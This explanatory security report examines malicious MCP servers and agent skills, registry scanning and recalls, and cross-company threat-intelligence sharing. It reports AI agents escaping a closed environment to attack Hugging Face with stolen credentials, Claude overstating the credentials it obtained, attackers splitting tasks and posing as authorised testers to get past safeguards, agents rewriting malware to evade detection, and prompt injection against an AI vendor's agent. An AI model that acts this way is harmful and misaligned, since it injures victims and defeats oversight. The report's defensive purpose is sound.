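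In 2025 somebody published an MCP server named postmark-mcp on npm so that agents could send messages through Postmark, an email service for businesses. Koi, a software security company, found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to September 17, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to September 25. Users therefore had no public warning for about eight days.

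Checking the publisher might have helped a little. Postmark says it had not published its MCP server on npm, and ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* reports that the attacker copied the code from Postmark's genuine project on GitHub. The official MCP Registry's check would have stopped the attacker from claiming Postmark's web domain, but not from listing the tool under a personal account. A scan of the first version would have found nothing. Comparing version 1.0.16 with 1.0.15 had the best chance of catching the attack, since it took one new line of code. A deployer who had pinned 1.0.15 would have been safe.

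The developer then deleted the package from npm, according to BeyondMachines. This stopped new downloads, but installed copies could continue leaking email. ThaiCERT counted more than 1,643 downloads. That figure does not identify the victims, and it is a poor guide to how many there were because it may include clean versions and repeat downloads.

Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025), an advisory published the day after Koi's report, told users to uninstall the tool, replace any credentials they had sent through it, and search their email logs for the hidden copies. It listed no CVE identifier, so a scan that looked only for CVEs would have missed the package. Deployers could follow the advice only if they knew they had the tool, and Koi's co-founder complained in ITPro's article that MCP servers "don't appear in any asset inventory".

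### What a recall needs

Installing a skill simply means copying a folder to the place where the agent looks for it, as Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, explain. The agent can go on using that copy after the registry has deleted the original. A recall therefore needs a record of each installation, including:

- the tool's name, version and hash
- the versions of any other software it brought with it
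- the machine and agent that use it, and since when
- the server's address, if the tool runs on somebody else's server
- a person who can act on a warning

The other software matters because developers rarely specify its exact version. Pandey and colleagues found 2,871 listings that relied on outside components, and 99% of them did not specify an exact version for at least one component. Two companies that install the same skill a week apart can therefore get different code, and perhaps only one of them gets malicious code. The shipping company can use the installation date to determine how far back to search its logs.

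A registry could hold these records itself, but a list of which companies run which tools would be valuable to attackers. Deployers could hold them instead, and their harnesses could download a list of recalled hashes every day and look for matches. The registry would then not need to know who had the tool. Koi's Clawdex tool already does something similar for OpenClaw users by comparing the skills on their machines with Koi's database of malicious ones. But users have to know about Clawdex and install it, and Koi has since found fake security scanners among the malicious skills in circulation. It would be safer for agent developers to build the check into the harness.

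### ClawHub before and after scanning

OpenClaw's public marketplace, ClawHub, grew much faster than people could check it. Early in 2026, Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on the site and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Koi attributed 335 of them to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. These skills listed an extra program as a prerequisite, and it stole users' passwords and other data. By February 16, the marketplace had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones.

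Other investigators also found malicious skills, but their numbers differed. According to Unit 42, the security company Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed from OpenClaw's first weeks. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand in an older copy of the catalogue, but did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. They also saw attackers republish the same skill under new names and authors, so removing one listing may not get rid of a skill for long.

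By March, ClawHub was using VirusTotal, a service that collects the results of about 70 antivirus engines, and its own scanner based on a language model. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), an insider's account from staff of the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia, describes a fuller process as of May 31. VirusTotal looks for known malware. A second scanner searches the text and code for dangerous commands and exposed passwords. The third, Nvidia's SkillSpector, uses a language model to judge whether the instructions give the agent too much power. Another language model then gives a verdict based on these results and information about the skill's origin. Digital signatures for skills were still only a proposal.

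Of 67,453 skills, ClawHub's system judged 61.9% clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) malicious. The malicious share is far below Koi's 12%, but it is unclear how much of the drop is due to scanning, because Koi had given ClawHub its list of skills to remove, the marketplace had grown more than twentyfold, and the two counts used different tests. Scanning had not caught everything by March, when *MalSkills* (2026) reported 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills on ClawHub and two other marketplaces that already had security checks.

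The 25,504 skills labeled suspicious are a bigger problem for the argument that screening takes little effort. The label means that somebody should review the skill before trusting it. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 4,250 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person.

### How many tools are malicious

Studies of skills and MCP servers report very different rates, largely because they look for different things. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, looked for deliberate attacks. They searched skills for suspicious patterns, ran the matches in isolated containers with fake credentials, and reviewed those that misbehaved. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, searched the code of MCP servers for weaknesses, most of which were careless settings. Pandey and colleagues had a language model read each skill for signs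 of malicious intent and then ran nearly all of them. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, compared the results of ClawHub's scanners with the judgment of two people.

| Study | Sample | Flagged automatically | Checked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills from two registries, January 2026 | 4,287, of which 762 behaved suspiciously when run | 157 of the 762 malicious |
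| *MalSkills* | Skills from seven registries | 620 | 400 malicious |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers from the official MCP Registry, August 2026 | 2,183 servers (15.2%) | 165 of 294 sampled findings correct |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, July and August 2026 | 338 (5.4%) | Review of flagged skills unfinished |
| Xiong and Zhang | 61,990 ClawHub skills, June 2026 | 24,148 by at least one of three scanners | 69 of 180 sampled skills, flagged and unflagged, needed review |

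The hand checks show why an automatic count can mislead. Kraishan's scanner reported serious weaknesses in 11.1% of servers, but the figure falls to about 7.6% after correcting for false alarms. Its warnings about command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the server, were right only 17% of the time. It found no tool poisoning, though it could have missed disguised instructions. A more selective detector can do better. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills. Reviewers checked a sample of the flagged skills and confirmed 83% of those on which they could reach a decision. They found 82 skills that hid an attack behind a useful function.

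The scanners' miss rate is harder to estimate. Pandey and colleagues read 140 randomly chosen skills that their system had passed and found none malicious, so probably less than about 2% of the skills it passes are malicious. Xiong and Zhang estimated that 24% of the skills passed by all three ClawHub scanners still needed human review. Both results can be true because a skill can need review without being malicious, for example if it handles passwords carelessly. The best of the three scanners caught 61% of the skills that needed review, and the worst caught 22%. These estimates come from a pool of 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could recover, so they may not hold for the whole marketplace.

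Deleted skills may also distort the figures. When *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) collected skills in December 2025, 17.3% of the entries in the first crawl pointed to projects that no longer existed. Registries and users tend to remove malicious skills once they find them, so a later count will miss some.

### Why agreement between scanners is a poor test

In the earlier example of a model developer and a cloud platform, investigating only the sessions that both detectors flagged removed nearly all the false alarms. On ClawHub, the same rule of requiring all scanners to agree would have let through at least 192 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, because SkillSpector, one of its three scanners, flagged only 14 of them. VirusTotal flagged 150, although this comparison favours it because its results fed into ClawHub's verdict. SkillSpector and VirusTotal look for different things,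 and a skill with harmless instructions can still carry a malicious program.

Scanners also disagree about skills on other marketplaces. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Of these skills, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five. A registry could review every skill that any scanner flagged, but it would then need many reviewers.

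Much of the disagreement arises because the same written instructions can be useful in one setting and harmful in another. "Read the user's email and send a summary to this address" could be an instruction for an ordinary email assistant or part of an attempt to steal information. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that saves meeting notes to the user's computer using the user's own login. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawHub judged it clean because it disclosed what it did.

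Holzbauer and colleagues tried to supply some of this context. They took 2,887 cases in which two scanners had flagged a skill, and had a language model check whether the surrounding GitHub project explained what the skill did. Only 15 cases still looked suspicious. Two researchers then examined 18 of the projects by hand and judged them all benign. This is encouraging, but a true malicious rate of up to about 15% could still produce no malicious projects in a sample of 18. An attacker could also write a convincing project around a malicious skill, and the method doesn't work on ClawHub, whose skills have no surrounding project.

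A registry also doesn't know what else the agent can do, such as whether it can already open the customer list and send email. Pandey and colleagues found 1,621 skills with high or critical exposure, meaning they could do serious damage if something went wrong, and four in five of these showed no sign of malicious intent. A registry could help by listing what each tool can reach, so that the deployer could judge the combination. It would have to work out each tool's reach itself, because only 13% of skill authors declared any tools their skill would use, and most of those who did left something out.

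### Tools that change after approval

Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official MCP Registry. About half had changed their description, packages or network address, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day, so a careful review at installation could be out of date within a day.

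The registry doesn't record tool definitions (the descriptions and inputs that a server presents to the model), so it can't compare old ones with new ones. Kraishan recommends recording them and asking users to approve any move to a new host. Until then, users' software could store the host it first connected to and warn them if the host changes.

Even with these measures, the operator of a remote server can change what it does without changing the listing. The registry can't use a hash to detect this, because the code runs on a machine it can't inspect. Regular testing would catch some problems. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 live MCP servers and registered 68 vulnerabilities as GitHub security advisories. But a dishonest operator could behave well during the tests and attack only selected customers.

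Registries that only link to files hosted elsewhere have a further weakness. When the owner of a GitHub project changes account names, a stranger may be able to claim the old name and put new code where the registry's link points. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills exposed to this, one with 2,032 downloads, and reserved the names to prevent misuse. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) reports that attackers could hijack 98 servers on mcp.so, an MCP registry, in this way and 111 through the maintainer's account. A registry can avoid the renaming problem by distributing its own copies, as ClawHub does.

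### Tools from outside the registry

Many tools never pass through a registry. Of the 238,180 distinct skills that Holzbauer and colleagues collected from GitHub and three marketplaces, 38% came only from GitHub. Companies also write private tools and share them internally. Marketplace screening misses these tools, but a harness that checked hashes against a recall list could still recognise a known malicious file wherever it came from.

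Malicious code can also get into a tool before its developer submits it. In September 2026 Google reported that a group called TeamPCP had poisoned the metadata that accompanies the code in open-source packages, so that AI assistants would recommend malicious packages to developers. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* covers the finding but gives no number of packages or victims. A developer who followed such a recommendation could build malware into an otherwise legitimate tool. To catch it, a tool registry would have to check the packages a tool depends on, and package sites would have to scan their metadata for text meant to mislead AI assistants.

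### How verdicts pass between registries

Registries need each other's findings because they often offer the same tools. Holzbauer and colleagues found that about a third of the skills they retrieved from GitHub duplicated ones they had already collected from marketplaces. If one marketplace removes a skill, an identical copy may stay available on another.

None of these studies describes a formal arrangement for passing verdicts between registries. Registries learn about malicious tools mostly from outsiders. They removed all 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues reported, while the platforms had not yet confirmed the 400 reported in *MalSkills*. Some registries also use outside security services. ClawHub consults VirusTotal, and Skills.sh displays results from several security companies, including Snyk. Ordinary packages are covered by the public database to which Amazon contributes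 and by published advisories such as the one on postmark-mcp.

A shared list of hashes would be a simple improvement. When one registry removed a skill, the others could automatically find exact copies, although an attacker could avoid a match by changing a single character. The other registries would also need the evidence behind the verdict. When Pandey and colleagues scanned 89 skills a second time, the new verdict matched the first only 84% of the time, so a "malicious" verdict shared without evidence could spread one scanner's mistake to other registries.

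Outside researchers can check a registry's verdicts only while they can see the files. Between March and June 2026, the public archive of ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible, and Xiong and Zhang had to rely on a copy they had saved in March. A registry has good reasons not to leave malware publicly available, but it could still give vetted investigators access to removed skills, with the dates and versions they need to trace who installed them.

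## Whether separate views of an attack can be joined

Two marketplaces can recognise the same malicious skill because they hold identical copies of a file. The victim of a break-in by an agent and the firm behind that agent rarely have such a file in common. Every proposal for pooling threat intelligence relies on two assumptions, neither of which always holds. The first is that another party has the missing evidence, and the second is that the parties can work out which of their records describe the same attack.

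### GTG-1002: the model developer saw it first

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed someone using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

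Over the next ten days Anthropic mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It told the public on November 13. The warning went from the model developer to the victims. This is the easier direction because an operator has to tell the agent which company to attack, so the targets' names were in Anthropic's records.

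Anthropic still needed the victims' evidence. It could see only what happened through Claude, and Claude often overstated its success, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work. A developer can't be sure from its own logs that a break-in happened until the target checks its systems. The attackers also seem to have handed their access to other teams, whose later work may not appear in Anthropic's records.

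It is less clear that pooling would have exposed the campaign sooner. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms carrying out authorised tests, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. A complaint from a target could have shown that the story was false. But the attackers mostly used common open-source testing tools, so their scans would have looked much like anybody else's and contained nothing to link them to Claude. Evidence from the victim's side can sometimes suggest that an attacker is using a model. In October 2025 the security company Volexity inferred this about another group from its nonsensical decisions, its pace and the variety of its campaigns, but such signs don't show whose model was used.

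Anthropic's public report annoyed many security researchers. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Kevin Beaumont, who wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes another researcher, who expected domain names, file hashes, network addresses and the names of the tools. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had sharing agreements with it.

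In reply, Klein mostly concedes the point about the public report. A hospital without such an agreement had nothing to search its logs for, and outsiders can't judge how useful the private indicators were. Beaumont also complained that the techniques were off the shelf and that defenders could already detect them. If so, publishing hashes of the tools would have achieved little, because honest testers use the same files. The attackers' network addresses would have been more useful.

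Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* calls the disclosure marketing but also defends it, arguing that only model providers can see this kind of misuse. That argument equally supports wanting the report and wanting more information in it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published ten months later, does include indicators for several cases, such as the addresses that attackers used.

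### Hugging Face: two investigations of one attack

In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the attack publicly before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. The timeline below draws on OpenAI's technical report, Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, and Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which summarises a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

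| Date in 2026 | Who saw or did what |
|---|---|
| May 26 | OpenAI's agents reached the internet from an environment meant to be closed; an internal team noticed |
| July 4 | The agents' activity caused an outage inside OpenAI, which revoked the credentials they had compromised and repaired a software flaw |
| July 11–13 | The agents attacked Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
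| July 20 | OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out |
| August 5 | OpenAI described the events at the conference |
| August 26 | OpenAI published its technical report |

Credentials connected the two investigations. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that had come up in OpenAI's internal investigation, but Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. According to Willison, that was how OpenAI learned who the attacker was. The match worked because Hugging Face had issued the credentials and both companies had a record of them. It was also partly luck, since OpenAI had made contact to have them revoked.

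The network addresses would instead have led an investigator to Modal, a cloud platform, and then to a Modal customer who was another victim. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* explains that the agents had set up a base in a coding environment that the customer had left open to the public. Hugging Face said that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised. To trace the attack any further, the investigator would have needed a log of who had connected to that environment.

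Hugging Face did have one unusual clue. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attacker and found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets of solutions to ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems find and exploit software flaws. Few ordinary criminals want those solutions, so an exchange with AI laboratories among its members could have asked which of them was running ExploitGym that week. A person could have answered in minutes, but comparing lists of addresses would not have revealed the answer.

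At best, a faster match would have saved about a week, the time between the end of the attack and OpenAI's discovery of it. It would probably not have stopped the attack, because the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. OpenAI already had the most valuable evidence, since its team had noticed the agents on the internet 46 days before the attack began. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI has accepted that some "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's technical report also concludes that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the activity as unsafe.

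OpenAI could have given Hugging Face one early warning around late May, when OpenAI's agents started finding Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI thinks this had nothing to do with the later attack, so revoking the credentials might not have prevented it, but a warning would still have given Hugging Face a reason to look for other exposed credentials. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident, alleging inadequate safeguards and misleading statements about safety. OpenAI rejects the allegations, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*.

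### One attacker, several companies' models

GTG-1002 relied on a single company's model. Google's reports from 2026 describe attackers who spread their work across several:

- In May, Google reported that two groups linked to China were using relay software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, according to Secure Blink's *Google discovers AI engineered zero day exploit bypassing security stacks*.
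- In September, it described another group linked to China that queried Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex to write attack scripts and phishing messages and to fix errors. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* summarises the case.
- In November, it described exploit_agent, a set of agents connected to several commercial and local models, which found flaws in web applications and attacked them without a person directing each step. Two months earlier Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system.

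An attacker can avoid notice by splitting work among several developers' models. If three developers each investigate any account that makes ten suspicious requests in a day, an attacker who makes 24 such requests will attract attention by sending them all to one developer, but not by sending eight to each. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect this to become a serious problem, and cite a compromise of Mexican government bodies and water utilities in which the attackers used OpenAI's models alongside Claude. They propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange that would collect signals from model developers, cloud platforms and other companies whose services agents depend on.

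Here other companies do hold the missing evidence, but it is hard to match because nothing in eight requests to Claude shows that they came from the same person as eight requests to Gemini.

Google could connect the models in the exploit_agent case because the operator had left a server exposed to the internet. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes stolen data, attack scripts and a configuration file with the operator's API keys, the secret strings that identify a customer's software to a model service. Such keys are excellent for joining records because the company that issued a key can look up everything the account did, but Google had these keys only because the attacker was careless.

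Sometimes no model developer has records of an attack. ITPro reports that the attackers in one campaign against American medical facilities ran a local model inside cloud accounts they had broken into. The cloud platform or the owners of the hijacked accounts might have noticed the extra computing.

The fastest case in Google's reports is a credential theft campaign from the second quarter of 2026. A criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run an operation that compromised thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations or people in less than six hours. The agents worked from the breached organisation's cloud and kept switching between legitimate addresses. Google's Mandiant unit investigated, and Google published the case in September.

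Nobody would have written and circulated a report within six hours. An automated feed could have been fast enough, but the addresses in it would have belonged to a victim. Other companies that blocked them might have cut off the victim's real traffic along with the attack.

### How join keys fail

An account name usually identifies a user only within the company that issued it, and criminals can register accounts in bulk. Mitchell (2026) describes in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* how attackers hid behind proxies, fraudulent accounts and stolen credentials. Developers could compare the payment cards or phone numbers behind accounts they have banned. These are harder to replace than a username, but an attacker using stolen details will create false matches.

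Credentials were enough to connect the separate views of the attack in the Hugging Face case, but a stolen credential can lead to the wrong person. Anthropic describes a political activist who ran attacks for a month entirely on stolen API keys, using software that mixed his requests with those of the keys' owners. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used another victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In both cases, the developer's records linked the attacks to innocent customers. Telling those customers is still worthwhile because fraudulent charges from this kind of theft have passed $100,000 in a single day, according to Help Net Security.

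Even the name of the model can be false. One group sold discounted access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' credentials. If one of those customers had been a criminal, investigators who seized his computer might have asked Anthropic for records it never had.

The Modal and six-hour cases show how an address can point to another victim. An address is more useful with an exact time, because the cloud platform can check who controlled the machine then. Infrastructure patterns also help analysts connect campaigns. Klein told CyberScoop that overlaps with the infrastructure of earlier groups were part of the evidence linking GTG-1002 to China.

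File hashes match only identical files. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 set up agents to check whether security products were detecting its malware. When a product detected it, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the malware until none did. Newer attack frameworks generate code for a single use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, so the hash from one victim may match nothing at the next. These frameworks still leave recognisable traces in their code and traffic, and Google has written rules to detect ARTEX, one of the most widely used. Google expects attackers to get better at hiding these traces.

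Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose attaching agent identifiers to an agent's traffic. These are persistent credentials that the recipient can verify cryptographically. They would start with agents that deal with critical infrastructure. If a normally well-behaved agent went wrong, the victim would know at once whom to contact. An attacker running its own agents would leave the identifier off. A power company could refuse all agents without one, but a public website that did so would probably lose too many legitimate visitors. OpenAI's agents might also have lost their identifiers, because one attached by OpenAI's harness wouldn't automatically be added to commands sent from somebody else's coding environment.

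Trace identifiers have a similar weakness, because they help only parties that pass them on. GTG-1002 ran its own MCP servers. The tools behind those servers sent victims ordinary network traffic, with no trace identifier that Anthropic could look up.

Two parties can sometimes match their records without any of these. If Anthropic knows that an agent scanned a particular company at 14:02, and the company's logs show a scan at that time, the two records very likely describe the same event. Matching by target and time works well for a small company at a quiet hour, but badly for a large company that strangers scan all day.

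Analysts can also match techniques by reading one another's work. In July 2026 Microsoft published a report on attackers who used hotel Wi-Fi systems to steal data and deliver malware. Anthropic had found GTG-20006 using the same method, and noted the match in its September report. This required someone to read and understand both accounts, but it did not require a shared identifier.

### Comparing lists without showing them

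Suppose a model developer and a cloud platform each have a list of suspicious network addresses, and neither wants to hand over its customers' data. Exchanging hashes of the addresses would hide very little. IPv4, the older and still common form of internet address, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, so either company could hash them all and find which ones match the other's list.

Private set intersection avoids this. In one well-known version, both companies use the same function H, which turns an identifier x into a number, and the same large prime number p. After every calculation they keep only the remainder from dividing by p. The developer chooses a secret power a, the platform chooses a secret power b, and they take these steps:

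1. The developer sends H(x)^a for each address x on its list.
2. The platform raises each number to the power b and returns the results in the same order.
3. The platform sends H(y)^b for each address y on its own list, in random order.
4. The developer raises those numbers to the power a and looks for values that appear in both sets of results.

The method works because the order of the powers makes no difference:

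(H(x)^a)^b = H(x)^(ab) = H(x)^(ba) = (H(x)^b)^a

Suppose p = 23, a = 3 and b = 5, and H gives 4 for an address. The developer calculates 4^3 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18, and the platform turns 18 into 3. If the platform has the same address, it calculates 4^5 = 1,024, which leaves 12, and the developer turns 12 into 3 as well. An address for which H gives 9 ends up as 6, so it doesn't match. In practice the numbers are so large that nobody can work out the secret powers. The platform also can't test a guess about the developer's list by itself, because it would have to raise H of the guess to the developer's secret power a.

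Each company still learns roughly how long the other's list is, and the developer learns which of its addresses the platform also considers suspicious. A match may be sensitive, for instance if it reveals that a well-known customer has had a break-in. A dishonest participant could fill its list with guessed addresses, or those of a competitor's customers, to find out which are on the other list. Limiting the length of lists would help, but the method cannot check whether a participant had a good reason to include an address.

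It also needs exact matches. H gives unrelated numbers for two inputs that differ by one character, so rebuilt malware won't match the original, and "Acme Ltd" won't match "ACME Limited". The parties can agree on spelling and round times to the nearest minute, but events a second apart may still round to different minutes, and two differently worded descriptions of the same technique would never match.

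Private set intersection protects the lists but does not improve the join keys. For the Hugging Face credentials, a phone call was simpler, because Hugging Face had issued them and was entitled to know about them. The method would be more useful to two model developers comparing the payment cards behind their banned accounts, since neither is entitled to the other's customer data. It is probably the most practical way to find some of the attackers who pool accounts.

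### Decoys that attract attacking agents

A honeypot is a decoy system, such as a fake company server, built to be attacked and to record what the attacker does. Its operator doesn't need logs from a partner. A honeypot also avoids much of the difficulty that rare attacks caused in the two-detector example, because real customers have no reason to use a decoy. Apart from search engines, researchers and people who arrive by mistake, most of its visitors are malicious.

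To study agents, a honeypot operator has to distinguish them from people and ordinary scripts. The honeypot could include a harmless written instruction that a language model might follow but a simple script would ignore. It could also measure how quickly a visitor reads an unfamiliar error message and responds sensibly. Neither sign is conclusive. A cautious agent, for example, might ignore the instruction. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want existing honeypot operators to start collecting data on agents. They also want governments and philanthropists to fund research into honeypots designed for agents.

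Decoys can also supply a join key that the attacker doesn't know about. An operator can plant a fake credential that exists nowhere else. If somebody tries it later, the operator knows which decoy it came from and can connect the theft with the attempt. This should work well against credential thieves. Google found a server with more than 23,800 stolen secrets and a dashboard for checking in real time whether they worked. A fake among them could have raised an alarm when the software tested it. OpenAI's agents used other organisations' publicly exposed credentials in the attack on Hugging Face, so they might also have picked up a planted one.

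The alarm would have shown that somebody was stealing credentials and the address they were using, which may well have been the Modal customer's. It wouldn't have identified OpenAI. Decoys are also much better at catching attackers who scan the whole internet than those who choose their victims. GTG-1002's operators picked about 30 organisations by name, so they would probably never have come across a decoy run by somebody else.

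### Which cases pooling would have sped up

If Hugging Face had been able to send the credentials or the ExploitGym clue to every large laboratory at once, OpenAI's agents would probably have been identified several days sooner. That would have mattered to the other organisations whose credentials the agents had used. But to prevent the attack, OpenAI needed to act on what its own staff had seen in May.

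In the GTG-1002 case, pooling intelligence would have done little to help Anthropic detect the attack, but it would have greatly helped organisations that Anthropic did not inform privately. They waited about eight weeks for a public report, which contained no indicators. Sharing intelligence quickly would also have helped Anthropic establish which of Claude's claimed successes were real.

The best reason for developers to exchange intelligence is that some attackers use several models, so no single company can see the whole campaign. These attackers are also the hardest to match across companies. Developers could start by comparing details of banned accounts and sending any API key found on a criminal's server to the company that issued it. This would miss attackers who run local models, and it would sometimes identify someone whose account or key was stolen instead of the attacker. In the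 six-hour campaign, sharing could have helped the owners of the stolen credentials replace them, but any defence quick enough to stop the theft would have had to be automatic and already in place.

A case from Anthropic's 2026 report suggests that speed would help most when an attacker reuses similar techniques against many companies. A Russian-speaking criminal broke into an AI vendor's testing system by planting instructions for its agent, then used the same infrastructure to try similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. A warning on the first day could have reached many of them before the attacker did. A description of the technique and a few addresses would have been enough, so the companies wouldn't have needed to match any records.

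## Whether organisations will share what they know

The attacker's first victim among those 30 AI companies would have had to write the warning, and all the benefit would have gone to the others. That vendor would have had to take engineers off the repair, pay lawyers to check the wording, and tell competitors that its agent had followed an outsider's instructions.

### Ten firms with something to share

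Suppose ten firms run similar agents. A firm that shares what it learns about attacks loses 3 units in staff time, legal review and embarrassment, and its report is worth 1 unit to each of the other nine. If all ten share, each receives 9 and loses 3, a net gain of 6. A firm that shares nothing while the other nine share gains the full 9.

A firm is always 3 better off keeping quiet, because if k of the other firms share, it gains k by keeping quiet and k − 3 by sharing. Economists call this free riding, and if every firm does it, each gains 0 instead of the 6 it would gain if all ten shared.

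The obvious remedy is to give reports only to firms that contribute. When the other nine share, a firm then gains 6 by sharing and 0 by refusing. The Cyber Threat Alliance's contribution rule works like this, but the rule has some weaknesses:

- A firm gains k − 3 by joining an exchange with k other contributors, so joining pays only when there are at least four. Somebody has to accept a loss at the start.
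- The exchange can check that a report arrived more easily than whether it was any use. A firm that files a worthless report at a cost of 0.5 gains 8.5, as long as the others do honest work.
- Publishing the lessons weakens the incentive. If outsiders can read more than two-thirds of what members learn, they gain more than 6 without joining.

The last of these is awkward for SAFE, the draft industry exchange, which plans to publish much of what it learns. It could warn members first and the public later, though a small firm outside the exchange might then learn of an attack too late.

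Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn analysed free riding in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). In their model, firms that share information can reach a given level of security for less money, so everyone could gain. But without added incentives, each firm tries to free-ride on the others' security spending and breaks its promise to share. Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose were more hopeful in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, better security attracts customers, and sharing and security spending rise together. Sharing is more valuable for large firms and in industries whose products are close substitutes.

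That seems to describe the AI laboratories, which are large and compete for the same customers. But customers can reward good security only if they notice it, and a company choosing between two agents can rarely tell which one better resists hidden instructions. Both papers are also theoretical and were written long before anyone was selling AI agents.

Legal risk can keep firms out of even a well-designed exchange. Suppose each firm's sharing carries a 1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost it 400. This adds an expected 4 to the cost of sharing, raising it from 3 to 7, and the gain from joining falls from 6 to 2. At a 2% chance, the total cost is 11, more than the 9 a member receives, so firms stay out even though they then get nothing. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), experts consulted by the Government Accountability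 Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, said that uncertainty over liability is a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools voluntarily.

### What American law protects

The main American law for encouraging such sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called CISA 2015, and easily confused with the agency CISA). It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other and with the government, and gives them legal protection when they do. The Act's indicators cover more than the traces defined earlier, since they can include a method of attack.

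**Lawsuits.** The Act blocks lawsuits over sharing or receiving an indicator, but not over the incident itself. The shipping company's customers could still sue it for losing their data, and its report might help them. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing it a security firm's report on its data breach. The bank said the report was legal work product, but the court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons anyway. The bank had also given it to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. A lawyer who remembers that case will be reluctant to send SAFE a detailed account within four business days.

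Companies are better protected when it comes to regulators. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, information shared with federal agencies under the Act is exempt from freedom of information requests, and regulators can't use it in proceedings against the company that shared it. The Act's protection from lawsuits is strongest for reports sent through designated Department of Homeland Security channels. Treasury houses GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws, so a company would want to know that its route for sending reports there qualifies. Industry associations quoted by Federal News Network wrote that the administration had made clear that the clearinghouse depends on the Act's protections.

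**Antitrust.** Competitors who exchange information privately can face accusations of collusion. The Act exempts exchanges of indicators and defensive measures, but it doesn't permit competitors to swap prices, customer lists or future plans. Model developers who compared the payment cards behind banned accounts would have a good argument that they were exchanging evidence of attacks, but they would have to leave out ordinary customers. The risk is modest even without the Act. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

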